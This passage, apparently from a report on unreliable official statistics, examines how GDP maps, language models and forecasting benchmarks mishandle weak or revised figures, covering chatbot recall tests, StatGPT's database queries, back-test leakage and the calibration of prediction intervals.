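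Another warning sign is a model that fits best where the data are poorest. In the poverty example, the model could fit the 60 extrapolated countries perfectly because their figures follow a rule, while growth explained only 30% of the differences among the 40 measured countries. Reporting accuracy separately for measured and imputed values takes a few minutes and reveals the problem.

The GDP maps contain a real case. At their coarsest resolution, with cells one degree wide, Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang's model explains 99.69% of the variation in Mozambique's cells and 99.64% in those of the United States. The American data cover areas that average about 2,500 square kilometres. The Mozambican areas average about 70,700, several times the size of a cell, so the researchers had to divide each area's GDP among its cells before they could train on it. The excellent fit for Mozambique is largely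 a fit to values that nobody measured at that scale. (High scores are also easy to get here, because output varies enormously between cities and empty land.)

Changes in GDP are harder to predict than levels. For regions left out of training, *Local GDP Estimates Around the World* reports that the model explains more than 92% of the variation in GDP levels and more than 62% in yearly changes. Within the training countries, the figure for yearly changes in the coarsest cells ranges from 93% in Finland to −231% in Thailand. A negative value means that the model did worse than guessing the average change for every cell, and in Thailand its squared errors were 3.3 times as large as that guess would produce. An analyst could use this map to see where Thai output is concentrated, but not which districts grew in a given year.

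A third sign is that the result changes when the model is retrained on another source of the same figure. The size of the change shows how much the conclusion depends on one producer's choices. Láng-Ritter and colleagues recommend WorldPop for large studies because it had the smallest gap, but GRUMP did much better once China was left out, so the best map depends on which region the analyst studies.

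Getting the same result with all three GDP maps is weak evidence that the result is reliable, because all three take their national totals mainly from the World Bank or the IMF. If a country's published GDP is 40% too low, switching maps won't reveal the error. To test a finding, an analyst should change the national total and the population map separately and retrain the model each time.

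## How language models recall, look up and repeat official figures

Predictive models take in whole datasets, while a language model usually deals with one figure at a time, in answer to a question. For example, the World Bank extrapolated a 2022 poverty rate of 34.8% for Nigeria before a survey found 41.8%. A chatbot that answers 52% has learned neither number, and one that answers 38% may have mixed the two. One that answers 34.8% has quoted an official source exactly but is still seven points away from the better estimate. Better lookup can prevent the first two errors but makes the third more likely.

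### Figures that models never learned

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tests how many official statistics language models can recall. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health, such as the country's fertility rate. The team asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, for a total of 1,500 questions per model. The correct answers came from each country's official statistics. The team tested six large general models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, and two small models adapted for Nigeria. Claude Opus 5 also marked the answers, accepting differences in rounding.

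In English, the models averaged 50% on US questions, 49% on UK questions and 20% on Nigerian ones. The three strongest scored between 66% and 79% on the US and UK questions, but no model got more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any language.

The models did poorly on the Nigerian questions even in English, one of the five languages tested, so the gap can't be due only to trouble with Yorùbá or Hausa. Letting them answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed the average score by less than two points. Language mattered more on questions where the models knew more. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered their scores by 22 to 24 points on the UK and US questions, but by only 9 on the Nigerian ones.

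The Nigerian questions are a narrow sample, because 81 of the 100 answers come from one 2025 report on a 2024 health survey. Some of the models may have finished training before the report came out, which could explain their errors. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did no better on the 2006 census, where they got 9.2% right. But only three questions draw on that census, too few to rule out training dates as part of the cause.

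A second test doesn't depend on one report. The team wrote about 120 questions in English for each of Africa's 54 countries and gave them to Claude Opus 5. It correctly answered 98% of the questions on politics and 96% of those on culture, but only 26% of those on statistics. Seychelles, one of the continent's richest countries, scored 29.4% overall and Chad scored 28.8%, so a rich country's figures aren't necessarily easier to recall.

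The 26% may slightly understate what the model had learned. The statistical answers come from the World Bank's main database and an international programme of health surveys, which sometimes disagree, for example on fertility rates. The team chose one source for each indicator, so a model that recalled the other source's figure may have been marked wrong.

Afolabi and colleagues think the cause is the figures' format. The figures are public, but they sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from running prose. The team didn't test this directly, but it fits one result from the Nigerian set, where the models correctly answered 59.8% of questions about the statistical system (such as what an abbreviation stands for) and 8.6% of those from the health survey. Models are also generally worse with numbers than with words. On an earlier benchmark about US counties, which the team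 cites, models scored about 57% on narrative questions and under 16% on numerical ones. Even so, the models in the team's own study did better on UK and US statistics than on those of any African country.

If the explanation is right, giving the model access to the tables will help more than training it on more web text. Until models have that access, an analyst should treat any statistic a chatbot recalls for an African country as a guess.

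### Looking a figure up in a report

Giving the model the source document often fails to fix its errors. The IMF statisticians Tebrake and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates for the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, from 2018 to 2025, with the latest issue of the *World Economic Outlook* as the source. They made the request ten times in one conversation, ten times in separate conversations, and five times with the report loaded. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, ChatGPT was right 34% of the time in the single conversation, 17% in separate ones and 14% with the report loaded. These percentages must refer to the individual growth rates, 56 in each table, because 34% of ten requests isn't a whole number.

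Five attempts are too few to conclude that loading the report made things worse, but loading it clearly didn't solve the problem. Some of the wrong values may have been correct in an earlier issue, because the IMF revises its figures between issues.

In *AfriEconQA*, Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues (2026) show more precisely where a lookup fails. They built 4,138 questions from 204 World Bank reports on African economies and tested four models on 826 of them. Each model answered first from memory, then with five passages picked from the reports by a search program, and finally with the passage that contained the answer. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and measured how closely the wording matched the reference answer. On questions about a single fact, GPT-5.5 scored 0.17 from memory, 0.76 with the search program and 0.83 with the right passage.

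The search program returned five passages for each question. At least one came from the right report for 96% of the questions, but the five included the passage with the answer for only half of the questions. World Bank reports repeat the same indicator for different years, countries and scenarios in almost identical sentences, so a neighbouring passage can easily contain a plausible wrong number.

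Several of the errors were near-misses:

- Asked for Somalia's inflation rate in 2024, a model gave the average for the year, 5.5%, when the reference answer was the December rate, 5.6%.
- Asked for Ghana's projected poverty rate in 2025, it gave 53.8%, which was a planning target, instead of the projection of 53.3%.
- Asked how much GDP Malawi would lose to climate change by 2050, it gave 15.7% from a wet-climate scenario instead of 15.8% from the baseline.

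These examples do little harm in themselves. The question about Somalia didn't specify which inflation rate, so an average of 5.5% is a reasonable answer. The Ghanaian and Malawian answers are within 1% of the reference, close enough for the benchmark's exact-match rule to accept them. But a model that confuses a target with a projection when they are half a point apart can also do so when they are ten points apart, and a reader who sees only the answer has no way to notice the error.

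### Mixing versions of the same figure

Even a model that finds the right indicator, country and year may give an outdated version of the number. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes a small British trial in which this happened. On 4 and 5 June 2025, two data scientists asked a range of chatbots and search tools how much UK GDP changed in each quarter of 1973. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), it grew by 4.9% and 0.2% in the first two quarters, then shrank by 0.9% and 0.4% in the last two.

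Only Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot got all four numbers right, and Copilot needed two attempts. Google's search summary gave 9.6% for the first quarter. Perplexity and a Meta model without web access each gave a different answer every time.

ChatGPT answered 5.0%, 0.1%, −0.9% and −0.4%, and only the figures for the first two quarters were wrong. The data scientists also found two ONS pages with different values for the same measure, apparently because the ONS had revised its figures for the first two quarters of 1973 sometime after 2018. ChatGPT may therefore have quoted outdated official figures, which a user could not tell apart from invented ones.

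Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in the Federal Reserve working paper *Total Recall?*, measured the mixing of versions directly. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 (the June 2024 version), without internet access, for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s, repeating each question ten times and averaging the answers. The model recalled unemployment and consumer price inflation well, with typical errors of 0.07 and 0.15 percentage points for the 2010s. For real GDP growth, which statisticians revise much more, the typical error was 1.07 points.

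The researchers then asked for the first release of GDP growth and, separately, for the fully revised figure. They compared the answers with both published series for 1980 to 2019 and calculated which weighted average of the two fitted best. When they asked for the first release, the best fit put about 66% of the weight on the first release and 34% on the revised figure. The weight on the revised figure rose to only 59% when they asked for that figure instead.

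US growth in the third quarter of 2026 can serve as an illustration, although the model's training data ended in April 2024. BEA first put it at 3.4% and then at 4.3%. These weights would give 3.7% for the first release and 3.9% for the revised figure. BEA published neither number, and the gap between the versions would shrink from 0.9 percentage points to 0.2.

Crane and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model learned from articles written at different times, many of which don't make clear which version of GDP they quote. But their calculation can't show whether the model averages the versions. BEA revises each quarter's figure many times, and a model that had learned one of the versions in between would produce similar weights. In either case, a user who asks for a specific version gets something else.

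The same study found other errors that affect anyone who wants recent or historical figures. The model's errors roughly doubled over the last year of its training data, probably because less had been written about those months. It also often dated data releases too early. When the researchers told it to ignore everything after a given quarter, its estimates for that quarter still leaned towards what happened in the next one. They call this last finding preliminary, because it appears only after they adjust for other factors.

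These errors are a problem for analysts who ask a model to forecast as if it were, say, 2008, because some of the information it uses became known only later.

Researchers have tested whether newer models remember economic outcomes, but apparently not whether they mix versions of the same figure. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the latest figures and asked them for forecasts, telling them to ignore everything after a stated date. Changing the date changed some of the forecasts, which suggests that the models drew on their memory of that period as well as on the figures.

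Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave seven open models from 2024 only the date of a quarter and asked whether US growth had been above or below 2%. Six of the seven did better than models trained only on earlier text, which couldn't have contained the answer. The modern models had therefore learned which years were strong. But the test used only first releases and offered only two answers, so it can't show whether models blend first releases with later revisions.

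Today's models may or may not still blend initial and revised figures. An analyst can check any model in a few minutes by asking it for both figures for several quarters with large revisions. The correct answers are in the Philadelphia Fed's Real-Time Data Set, which keeps every vintage of the main US series.

### How StatGPT fetches the published number

The IMF's StatGPT avoids these problems by never asking the language model for a number. Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, gives the main idea as using AI to write a query for a structured dataset. It works in the following steps:

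1. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as how much Nigeria's economy grew in 2024.
2. The language model turns the question into a query that specifies a dataset, a country, an indicator and a year. The query contains no figure for growth.
3. The software sends the query to the official database through an API, an interface that lets programs request data. The query follows SDMX, a standard that statistical organisations have used since the early 2000s to exchange data.
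4. The database returns the number it has stored.
5. The language model puts that number into its answer.

Tebrake uses a debt figure to show why this matters. A chatbot gave 117.1, which matched neither figure in the IMF's database, 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. A query has to specify gross or net debt, so anyone who reads it can see which one the model chose.

The main remaining error is choosing the wrong series. "Inflation" in the United States can refer to changes in the consumer price index, the price index for personal consumption or the price index for GDP, all official. A query for the wrong one returns an exact number for a different measure. Analysts should ask to see the query, or at least the full name of the series, and keep it with the result.

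StatGPT is also limited to what the databases offer, so it can't retrieve figures that exist only in PDF tables. Tebrake and colleagues therefore ask statistical agencies to open their data to structured queries. When the Market Research Society looked at StatGPT in July 2025, the tool wasn't connected to British national sources, and the society's data scientists had seen only demonstrations. They thought the approach was sound in principle but wanted to test it.

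For users without such a tool, the IMF's statisticians suggest a series of prompts that start with the general topic, narrow it down to one dataset and only then ask for the number.

Retrieval prevents a model from blending versions of a figure, but the user may still get the wrong one. A query normally returns the current figure, so an analyst who wants to know what policymakers saw at the time needs a database that keeps earlier versions and a query that specifies the date.

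### Exact quotations of weak figures

StatGPT can work as intended and still return a misleading official figure. If it had existed in 2011, a query about Argentina's inflation rate would have returned the official figure, which was far below independent estimates. A query about Nigerian poverty in 2022, made before the new survey, would have returned 34.8%.

Kroese argues that numbers that are close but wrong are more dangerous than wildly wrong ones because they are harder to detect. This applies even more strongly to a weak figure that a chatbot quotes exactly. Users usually catch a chatbot's mistake by checking its number against the source, but here the two match, so users have less reason to look further. The name of an official database beside the number may make it seem more reliable, although the name shows only where the number came from.

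The closest evidence suggests that a model would rate a source too highly if an analyst asked it whether the source is sound. Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, gave several GPT models the IMF's country reports from 2016 to 2024, leaving out the two pandemic years. The models rated from 1 to 4 how well each report covered the links between a country's financial system and its economy, and economists answered the same questionnaire.

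The models gave higher ratings than the economists did, and their ratings varied less. In 2024 the best of them, GPT-o1, agreed with the economists 75% of the time on whether a report deserved at least a 3. But 29% of the reports it rated 3 or higher had received less than 3 from the economists. The models' ratings also differed less between countries. Economists rated reports on low-income countries 0.77 points lower than reports on advanced economies, while GPT-5 rated them only 0.41 points lower.

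Ganum and Atashbar suggest that the models may give a report credit for mentioning a topic without judging how well it covers it. They also point out that economists may grade reports against each other, while a model sees one report at a time, so part of the gap may come from the economists' method. The ratings measure the quality of the reports' analysis, not of their data. Still, a model that gives credit for mentions might accept a country's statistics because the report contains a section on statistical methods. Newer models may be stricter, and an analyst can test this by asking them about a few figures with known problems.

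### What a database should send with each number

A language model can warn a user about a weak figure only if the warning comes with the figure or the model already has that information from another source. Tebrake and colleagues call for richer metadata, the descriptive information attached to a data series, so that people and programs can interpret the series correctly. In an abstract for a statistics congress, they note that many statistical systems invest heavily in accuracy but do much less to help users access and interpret the data.

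For weak figures, the most useful metadata are the date of the last survey or census, the method that produced the value, and its revision history. The table shows possible entries for two figures. The Nigerian column describes the poverty rate as it stood before the new survey.

| | Nigeria's poverty rate, 2022 | US real GDP growth, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 34.8% | 4.3% |
| Last measurement | Household survey of 2018 | Source data for the quarter, still incomplete |
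| Method | Extrapolated using national accounts | Second of three estimates |
| Revision history | No new survey since 2018 | 3.4% on 29 October, 4.3% on 25 November, next estimate due 23 December |

With the Nigerian column, a chatbot could answer that the World Bank estimated the rate at 34.8% without a new survey, and that the last measured rate was 34.2% in 2018. The answer would still include the weak figure, but a planner would know that the last survey predated the pandemic.

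Much of this information already exists, but it is often stored separately from the number. A program that requests only the World Bank's poverty series, for example, won't receive the survey date, which is in a separate country table. Statistical offices would have to attach the information to each value, because a single series can contain measured, interpolated and extrapolated years.

A statistics office may record in its metadata how it fills gaps if asked, but a government that alters its inflation figures won't label them as altered. Alongside the metadata, a database could send an outside assessment, such as the IMF's grade for a country's statistics, and an independent series where one exists. For Argentina in 2011, a reader would then have seen the official inflation figure of 10% beside an independent estimate of at least 25%.

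### Benchmarks that reward repetition

Most tests of language models treat the official figure as the correct answer. This makes sense for testing whether a model can report what a statistics office published, as NaijaFacts and AfriEconQA set out to do. But the scores are often taken to show how much a model understands about a country's economy, and when the official figures are weak, a model that reports them correctly can still be wrong about the economy.

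Afolabi and colleagues instructed the models to reply with only the answer. A model that gave the official total for Nigeria's population would have been marked correct. Adding a warning about the old census behind that total would have broken the instructions, and giving an independent estimate instead would have been marked wrong.

AfriEconQA uses a language model as a secondary judge, instructed to treat the reference answer as true and "not decide the reference itself is wrong". An answer that contradicts the reference can score at most 3 out of 10. If the reference answer for Nigeria's 2022 poverty rate came from a report that still used the extrapolation, the judge would have to penalise a model that answered 41.8%, the better estimate. Ajayi and colleagues state that their answers reflect one edition of each report and that later revisions are outside the benchmark's scope.

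Three people also checked 200 of the reference answers against the World Bank's reports. Where a majority agreed on a verdict, they judged 95% of the answers correct. This shows that the benchmark copied the reports accurately, but it isn't evidence that the reports' figures were right.

If developers train models to do well on such tests, the models could learn to state official numbers confidently and leave out the caveats that analysts need. Benchmark designers could reduce this risk by marking the published figure and its background separately. After asking for Nigeria's poverty rate in 2022, a test could ask whether the figure came from a survey or an extrapolation, and which year the last survey covered. A marker can check both answers, and a model that had memorised only the 34.8% figure would fail both questions.

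## Testing and calibrating forecasts against uncertain figures

Forecasters usually score a forecast by comparing it with the official figure. That figure may be wrong or may change after the test, so a good score doesn't always mean the forecast was accurate.

### Choosing which figure to forecast

Suppose one economist had forecast US growth of 3.5% for the third quarter of 2026 and another 4.2%. The 3.5% forecast would have looked almost perfect against BEA's first estimate of 3.4%, but the 4.2% forecast would have been closer to the revised estimate of 4.3%. The December estimate could change the ranking again.

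The first release is the right target for someone who needs to know which number will come out, such as a central banker preparing for the next meeting. It arrives soon, and later revisions don't change it. But the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) fills gaps in its first estimate with trend projections, so a model scored on first releases is judged partly on how well it predicts those projections instead of the economy.

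Scoring a forecast against a later vintage of the data uses more complete figures. This suits a finance ministry, whose tax revenue depends on what the economy actually produced. The forecaster has to wait longer for a score and should fix the waiting time in advance. Scoring against the database's current figures mixes data at different stages of revision, because a quarter from 2010 has been revised many times and the latest quarter has not been revised at all.

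Planners need forecasts of the true number of poor people. The best available test of such a forecast is a later measurement with different errors, such as the survey that put Nigeria's poverty rate for 2022 seven percentage points above the extrapolated figure.

A model can also forecast both a figure's first published value and the value in force 180 days later, as *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) proposes. This design treats neither value as the final truth, and it estimates how closely the two move together, which determines how large a revision to expect.

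Suppose the first release has a standard deviation of 1.0 point around its forecast, and the revision is independent of it with a standard deviation of 0.6. The later value then has a standard deviation of 1.17 (the square root of 1.0² + 0.6²). Treating the forecasts of the first and later values as unrelated would give the revision a standard deviation of 1.54 points (the square root of 1.0² + 1.17²), more than twice the correct 0.6. This is too high because a surprise in the first release mostly carries over into the later value and cancels out of the difference.

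Ahmed has run the design only on synthetic data. It is not yet known whether a record of past revisions improves forecasts of real figures.

### Two leaks that flatter a back-test

Analysts usually estimate how well a model will forecast by running a back-test, in which the model forecasts past periods and they compare the results with what happened. For the test to be fair, the model must use only information that forecasters could have had at the time.

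A model's training data may already include the outcome it is being tested on. General forecasting models learn from huge collections of past series, so a model trained on data up to 2024 may have been trained on the 2009 figures that it has to predict in a back-test.

The model may also have been trained on revised figures. For example, a simple rule might forecast next quarter's growth as the average of 2% and the latest quarter's growth. On 30 October 2026, it would have forecast 2.7%, based on the 3.4% growth figure available then. An analyst who repeats the exercise with data downloaded in December gets 3.15%, because the growth figure has been revised to 4.3%. If revised figures describe the economy better, the back-test will make the rule look more accurate than it could have been at the time.

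An analyst can measure the leak from revised data by running the back-test twice, once with the figures as they stood on each date and once with today's figures for the same periods. Ahmed's software includes this comparison. The gap between the two scores shows how much the revised data inflated the model's accuracy, but not whether the model's training data already included the outcomes.

In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) built a small forecasting model to close both leaks. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, sudden jumps and other patterns. None of these series came from real data, so the model couldn't have memorised any real outcome.

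The next stage trained the model on the behavior of the US economy, using ALFRED, an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that keeps US series as they stood on past dates. Each dated version, or vintage, contains too few months to train on. Carriero and colleagues therefore fitted standard econometric models to each vintage and used them to simulate more data with the same patterns. They also resampled blocks of months from the vintage. Together, these methods produced 2,100 artificial datasets per vintage. Training on them takes about nine minutes, so the team could repeat it for every forecast date.

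Carriero and colleagues tested MACROCAST on 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, with forecasts for the current month and up to 12 months ahead. They scored each forecast against the figure published about six months after the month it covered. In about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon, MACROCAST beat a simple benchmark model that forecasts each series from its own latest value. Overall, it also matched or surpassed Chronos-2, which they call the strongest general forecasting model available and which has 120 times as many parameters.

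MACROCAST's gains over the benchmark were mostly small. For the typical series, its error was about 4% lower for the current month, 3% lower for the next month and 0.5% lower a year ahead. Employment was the main exception, with an error 25% lower one month ahead. On 18 headline indicators, Chronos-2 was more accurate at five of the six horizons reported.

Chronos-2's lead on the headline indicators could come from skill or from having seen the outcomes, and the comparison can't show which. MACROCAST's 3% gain is therefore a better guide to future performance than a larger gain from a test with data leakage. But MACROCAST's test leaves out the first half of 2020, so it is a poor guide to crises. MACROCAST also produces ranges, but the published results cover only its central forecasts, so nobody yet knows whether the ranges are well calibrated.

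### Giving a language model a false date

Retraining a large language model for every forecast date is impractical, so researchers often tell the model to ignore everything after a certain day. *Fake Date Tests* checks whether this instruction works.

In one example, the prompt is dated 15 May 2005. It gives the Federal Reserve's interest rate (3.0%), growth and inflation, and asks the model to forecast the interest rate a year ahead without using any other knowledge from after 15 May 2002. The researchers repeat the request many times. They then move the date of the forecast to a year after the model's release, change nothing else, and repeat the test. A model that follows the instruction should produce the same spread of forecasts both times. If the spreads differ, the model has probably used its memory of 2005 and 2006.

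Reading the model's explanation can't replace this comparison. In the example, the language model Kimi-K2 forecast 5.0% and justified it with the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s. The argument is sensible, but the Federal Reserve had set its rate at 5% by 15 May 2006, so one correct answer can't show whether the model worked out the figure or remembered it.

Another version of the test moves the knowledge limit up to the real forecast date, so the model may use all its training data up to May 2005, including speeches, policies and news from the time. For a forecast made after its training ends, its only information about recent events is what the prompt contains. A back-test can therefore overstate future accuracy even if the model uses no information from after the forecast date. Access to news searches may reduce the difference.

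None of the language models passed either version, though newer models might. Failing is good reason to distrust a back-test, but passing wouldn't prove that it is free of leaks, since the tests can miss some.

The cleanest alternative is to score only forecasts of events after the model's release, but economic figures arrive slowly, and small differences between models are hard to detect in a short record. Arunkumar and colleagues used language models to read Federal Reserve statements and minutes as an aid to nowcasting US growth over 50 quarters. They compared models that could have known the outcomes with models trained only on earlier text. Any advantage from memory was a few percent of the forecast error, too small for the test, which could reliably detect only differences of about 9% to 13%.

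Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing memory directly, with questions that give only a date. Most modern models beat models trained on earlier text on such questions. Models without access to the outcomes still scored up to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because some eras had more strong quarters than others. An analyst who compared a modern model only with chance could mistake such guesses for memory.

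### Testing nowcasts where vintages are missing

ALFRED and the Philadelphia Fed's Real-Time Data Set make these tests possible for the United States. Most low-income countries seem to have no comparable public archive. The World Bank has kept old versions of its main database since 2014, and the April and October editions of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* show what its staff believed at the time. Both mix official figures with staff estimates, so they don't always show what a national office had published by a given date. Anyone who forecasts for such a country should save a dated copy of the data with every forecast, so that the forecasts can be tested fairly after a few years.

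Without real vintages, researchers can build approximate ones. Akbal and Giannone, whose model estimates missing quarterly growth rates, started from recent data and removed every figure that a country would not yet have published on the forecast date, given its usual delay. But the remaining figures are revised ones. An approximate vintage for 2018 built from Nigeria's latest series, for example, would contain results of the 2025 rebasing. Such a test therefore probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat, by an amount that depends on how much each country revises its figures.

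Sixty-six emerging and developing economies publish only annual GDP, typically six months to a year after the year ends. Eritrea's latest delay was 522 days, so its growth figure for 2025 may not appear until the middle of 2027.

Akbal and Giannone use other countries' data to estimate a country's growth before its own figures are published. Their model describes each country's growth as a mix of shared movements (global, regional, by income group and by type of economy) and a country-specific part. Quarterly figures from richer countries show the shared movements early. More than 96% of exports from countries without quarterly GDP go to countries that publish more often, which is one reason to expect the two groups' economies to move together.

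For a country with only annual figures, the model's four quarterly estimates must average to the published annual rate. If the country reports growth of 4%, the quarterly estimates might be 2%, 3%, 5% and 6%. The average comes from the country's own statistics office, but the pattern within the year comes largely from other countries' data.

This works best where economies move together. Shared movements account for 68% of the variation in growth for the world as a whole, but only 39% in sub-Saharan Africa and 29% in the Middle East and North Africa. The model uses no monthly data from the country itself, so a failed harvest there will not affect the estimate until the annual figure comes out.

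Akbal and Giannone tested the quarterly estimates on Kenya and Saudi Arabia, which began publishing quarterly GDP in 2010. They hid the quarterly figures, ran the model as if both countries still published only annual ones, and found that its estimates correlated strongly with the hidden data. This supports the method, although both countries are much better documented than Eritrea.

A broader test covered annual growth from 2022 to 2024 in countries that publish only annual figures. Akbal and Giannone compared both the model's estimates and the IMF's projections with the growth rates that the countries published later. The model was about as accurate as the IMF, whose staff also draw on trade data, surveys and specialists for each country.

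This is a good result for a model with so little information, but the test compared its forecasts with published figures, so it can't detect a bias that the model learned from a country's past figures. The test also excluded countries that had not yet published a figure, probably including some with the weakest statistics offices. Few figures for 2024 were available.

The scatter charts in the paper show considerable errors for both the model and the IMF. Across emerging and developing economies from 2018 to 2023, the model's estimate for a given year moved by 3.2 points on average between October and the following April. The errors of two estimates that differ by 3.2 points must add up to at least 3.2, so the model's average error across the two dates was at least 1.6 points. The IMF's projections moved by 1.2 points, which gives a minimum of 0.6. The IMF's real errors may be much larger,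 because a forecaster who rarely changes a projection can still be wrong. Both averages include the pandemic, when all forecasts moved a lot.

Data from inside the country should help. *Nowcasting GDP Growth for Kenya* (Danov, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) combines official monthly indicators with digital transaction data. According to an IMF (2025) magazine article, the estimate builds up during the quarter as consumer spending data come in first, remittances follow after two weeks, and trade, tourism, electricity and money supply figures arrive after about 40 days. This gives a good indication of the quarter in half the usual time. Giannone expects transaction data to be far more informative in low-income countries than in rich ones, where some indicator comes out almost every day. However, digital payments can also grow because people switch from cash to phones, and a model that didn't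 allow for this would count the switch as economic growth.

The Czech National Bank has a random forest of 1,000 simple forecasting models that predicts quarterly GDP, a much better measured target. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the model's forecasts missed by 0.22 percentage points on average, and those of the bank's economists missed by 0.21. Both worked from the same data on the same day. The economists could also use all the bank's models and their own judgement, while the random forest ran without human intervention.

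The Czech National Bank has compared AI and economists' GDP forecasts live since 2023, which largely avoids the leaks that affect back-tests. But the comparison can cover only about 15 quarters, far too few for a difference of 0.01 points to mean anything. The result supports the title of the governor's lecture at Kyoto University, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, but not a claim that either is better.

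Even here, the choice of data vintage could matter more than the choice of forecaster. The average US revision is 1.21 points at an annual rate, or about 0.3 points of growth in one quarter. If Czech revisions are similar and the bank's errors refer to growth in one quarter, revisions could move the figure being forecast by more than either forecaster's average error.

The Czech and low-income results also can't be compared directly, because one concerns quarterly growth in a single country and the other annual growth in dozens. The Czech result is still much better evidence about the economy. Czech statisticians work from regular business surveys and tax records, so a forecast close to their figure is probably also close to actual growth. Where a statistics office extrapolates from an old survey, a forecast can be just as close to the published figure but several percentage points from actual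 growth.

### How often a 90% interval contains the true value

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and a forecaster is well calibrated if their 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. In practice, the outcome is a published figure, and the kind of error in that figure affects how often the same intervals contain the true value.

Suppose a model forecasts growth in a country where the published figures contain only random error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The model's forecasts miss true growth with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. All errors follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to each other. Against published figures, the forecasts miss by

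√(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12 points.

The forecaster sets the 90% interval at 1.645 standard deviations, or 1.645 × 1.12 = 1.84 points, either side of the forecast, and 90% of published figures fall inside it. The gap between true growth and the forecast has a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, so the same interval extends 1.84 standard deviations either side and contains the true value about 93% of the time. It is slightly wider than it needs to be, which does little harm.

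Suppose the government also overstates growth by 0.7 points every year, as an autocracy would if it reported true growth of 2% as 2.7%. The model learns from the published figures, so its forecasts are also 0.7 points too high. The interval still contains 90% of published figures, so it passes its test. But it now runs from 1.14 points below an unbiased forecast of true growth to 2.54 points above it, and it contains true growth about 87% of the time.

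An upward bias of 2 percentage points shifts the interval to between 0.16 and 3.84 points above an unbiased forecast, so it contains true growth only about 44% of the time. An autocracy that exaggerated growth by 35% would produce this bias if its economy truly grew by 5.7% a year.

Extrapolated figures can do even more damage. Suppose an office without recent surveys publishes a smooth series that hardly reacts to booms and droughts. The series is easy to predict, so the model misses it by only 0.5 points, and the forecaster sets the interval at 0.82 points either side. If true growth varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval contains it about 22% of the time.

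| Published series | Forecast error against published figures | 90% interval | Published figures inside | True values inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error of 0.5 | 1.12 | ±1.84 | 90% | 93% |
| Random error and bias of 0.7 | 1.12 | ±1.84 | 90% | 87% |
| Random error and bias of 2 | 1.12 | ±1.84 | 90% | 44% |
| Smooth extrapolation | 0.50 | ±0.82 | 90% | 22% |

All four forecast intervals pass a calibration test against published figures, but the worst one, for the country without surveys, is also the narrowest. A government comparing forecasts across countries might conclude that this country was the easiest to plan for. Its interval would have to be six times as wide, at 4.9 points either side, to contain true growth 90% of the time.

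Calibration can account for random error in published figures, because this error makes past forecasts miss by more and so widens the interval. It can't detect a bias that the model has learned, or variation that the published series leaves out, because neither makes the forecasts miss the published figures. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from past errors, has the same limit if those errors are measured against published figures.

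Average coverage across many countries can hide poor coverage in some of them. Suppose a forecaster uses one interval width for 100 countries, and forecasts typically miss by 1 point in 80 of them and by 3 points in the other 20. An interval of 2.37 points either side gives 90% coverage overall, but it covers about 98% of outcomes in the 80 countries and only 57% in the other 20, which are likely to have the weakest statistics. Forecasters should report coverage separately for countries with and without recent surveys.

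Such checks need many forecasts to detect a small shortfall in coverage. If 90% intervals are accurate, they will typically contain between 84% and 96% of outcomes in a test of 100 independent forecasts. A test of that size would therefore miss a shortfall as small as the one in the table, where coverage is 87%, even if the true values were known. Coverage of 44% or 22% would be obvious after 20 or 30 comparisons with independent measurements.

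### Writing questions that official figures will settle

Forecasting tournaments, AI benchmarks and government plans often turn a forecast into a question with a definite answer, such as whether US growth in the third quarter of 2026 would exceed 4%. Based on the published figures, the answer was no on 29 October and yes on 25 November. Two careful judges who checked on different days could have settled the question differently and given the same forecast different scores.

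A question needs a source, a vintage and a date. For Nigeria, a usable version would be:

"Will Nigeria's real GDP growth for 2026, excluding taxes on products, be above 3.5% in the first full-year estimate that the National Bureau of Statistics publishes? Later revisions don't count. If the bureau publishes no estimate by 30 June 2027, the question is void."

The source should identify the exact series as well as the office, because an office may publish growth with and without taxes on products.

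If the question concerns a later vintage, Ahmed's rules for targets show how to define it. The answer is the value in force on a fixed day, such as 180 days after the first release, not the next revision after that day or the value in the database when someone checks. If the office hasn't revised the figure by then, the first release stands. If no record shows the value on that day, the question has no answer, and nobody should substitute a newer figure.

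Growth rates should use figures for both years from the same release. Questions about the level of GDP should also include a rule for rebasing, since a rebasing as large as Nigeria's would decide almost any question about whether GDP will pass some threshold.

A forecasting question's deadline should allow for the country's usual delay in publishing data. A question about Eritrea's growth in 2025 can't be settled by December 2026, because the figure won't be out by then. A question about poverty should also say whether an extrapolated rate counts. The answer to "Was Nigeria's poverty rate above 40% in 2022?" is no according to the World Bank's extrapolation and yes according to the later survey.

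A forecaster who believes that a government overstates growth should still predict the overstated figure, because the forecast will be checked against it. The probability is then about what the statistics office will publish. An analyst who presents it to a minister as the chance that the economy will actually grow by that much is answering a different question without saying so.

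## Correcting figures and predictions with independent measurements

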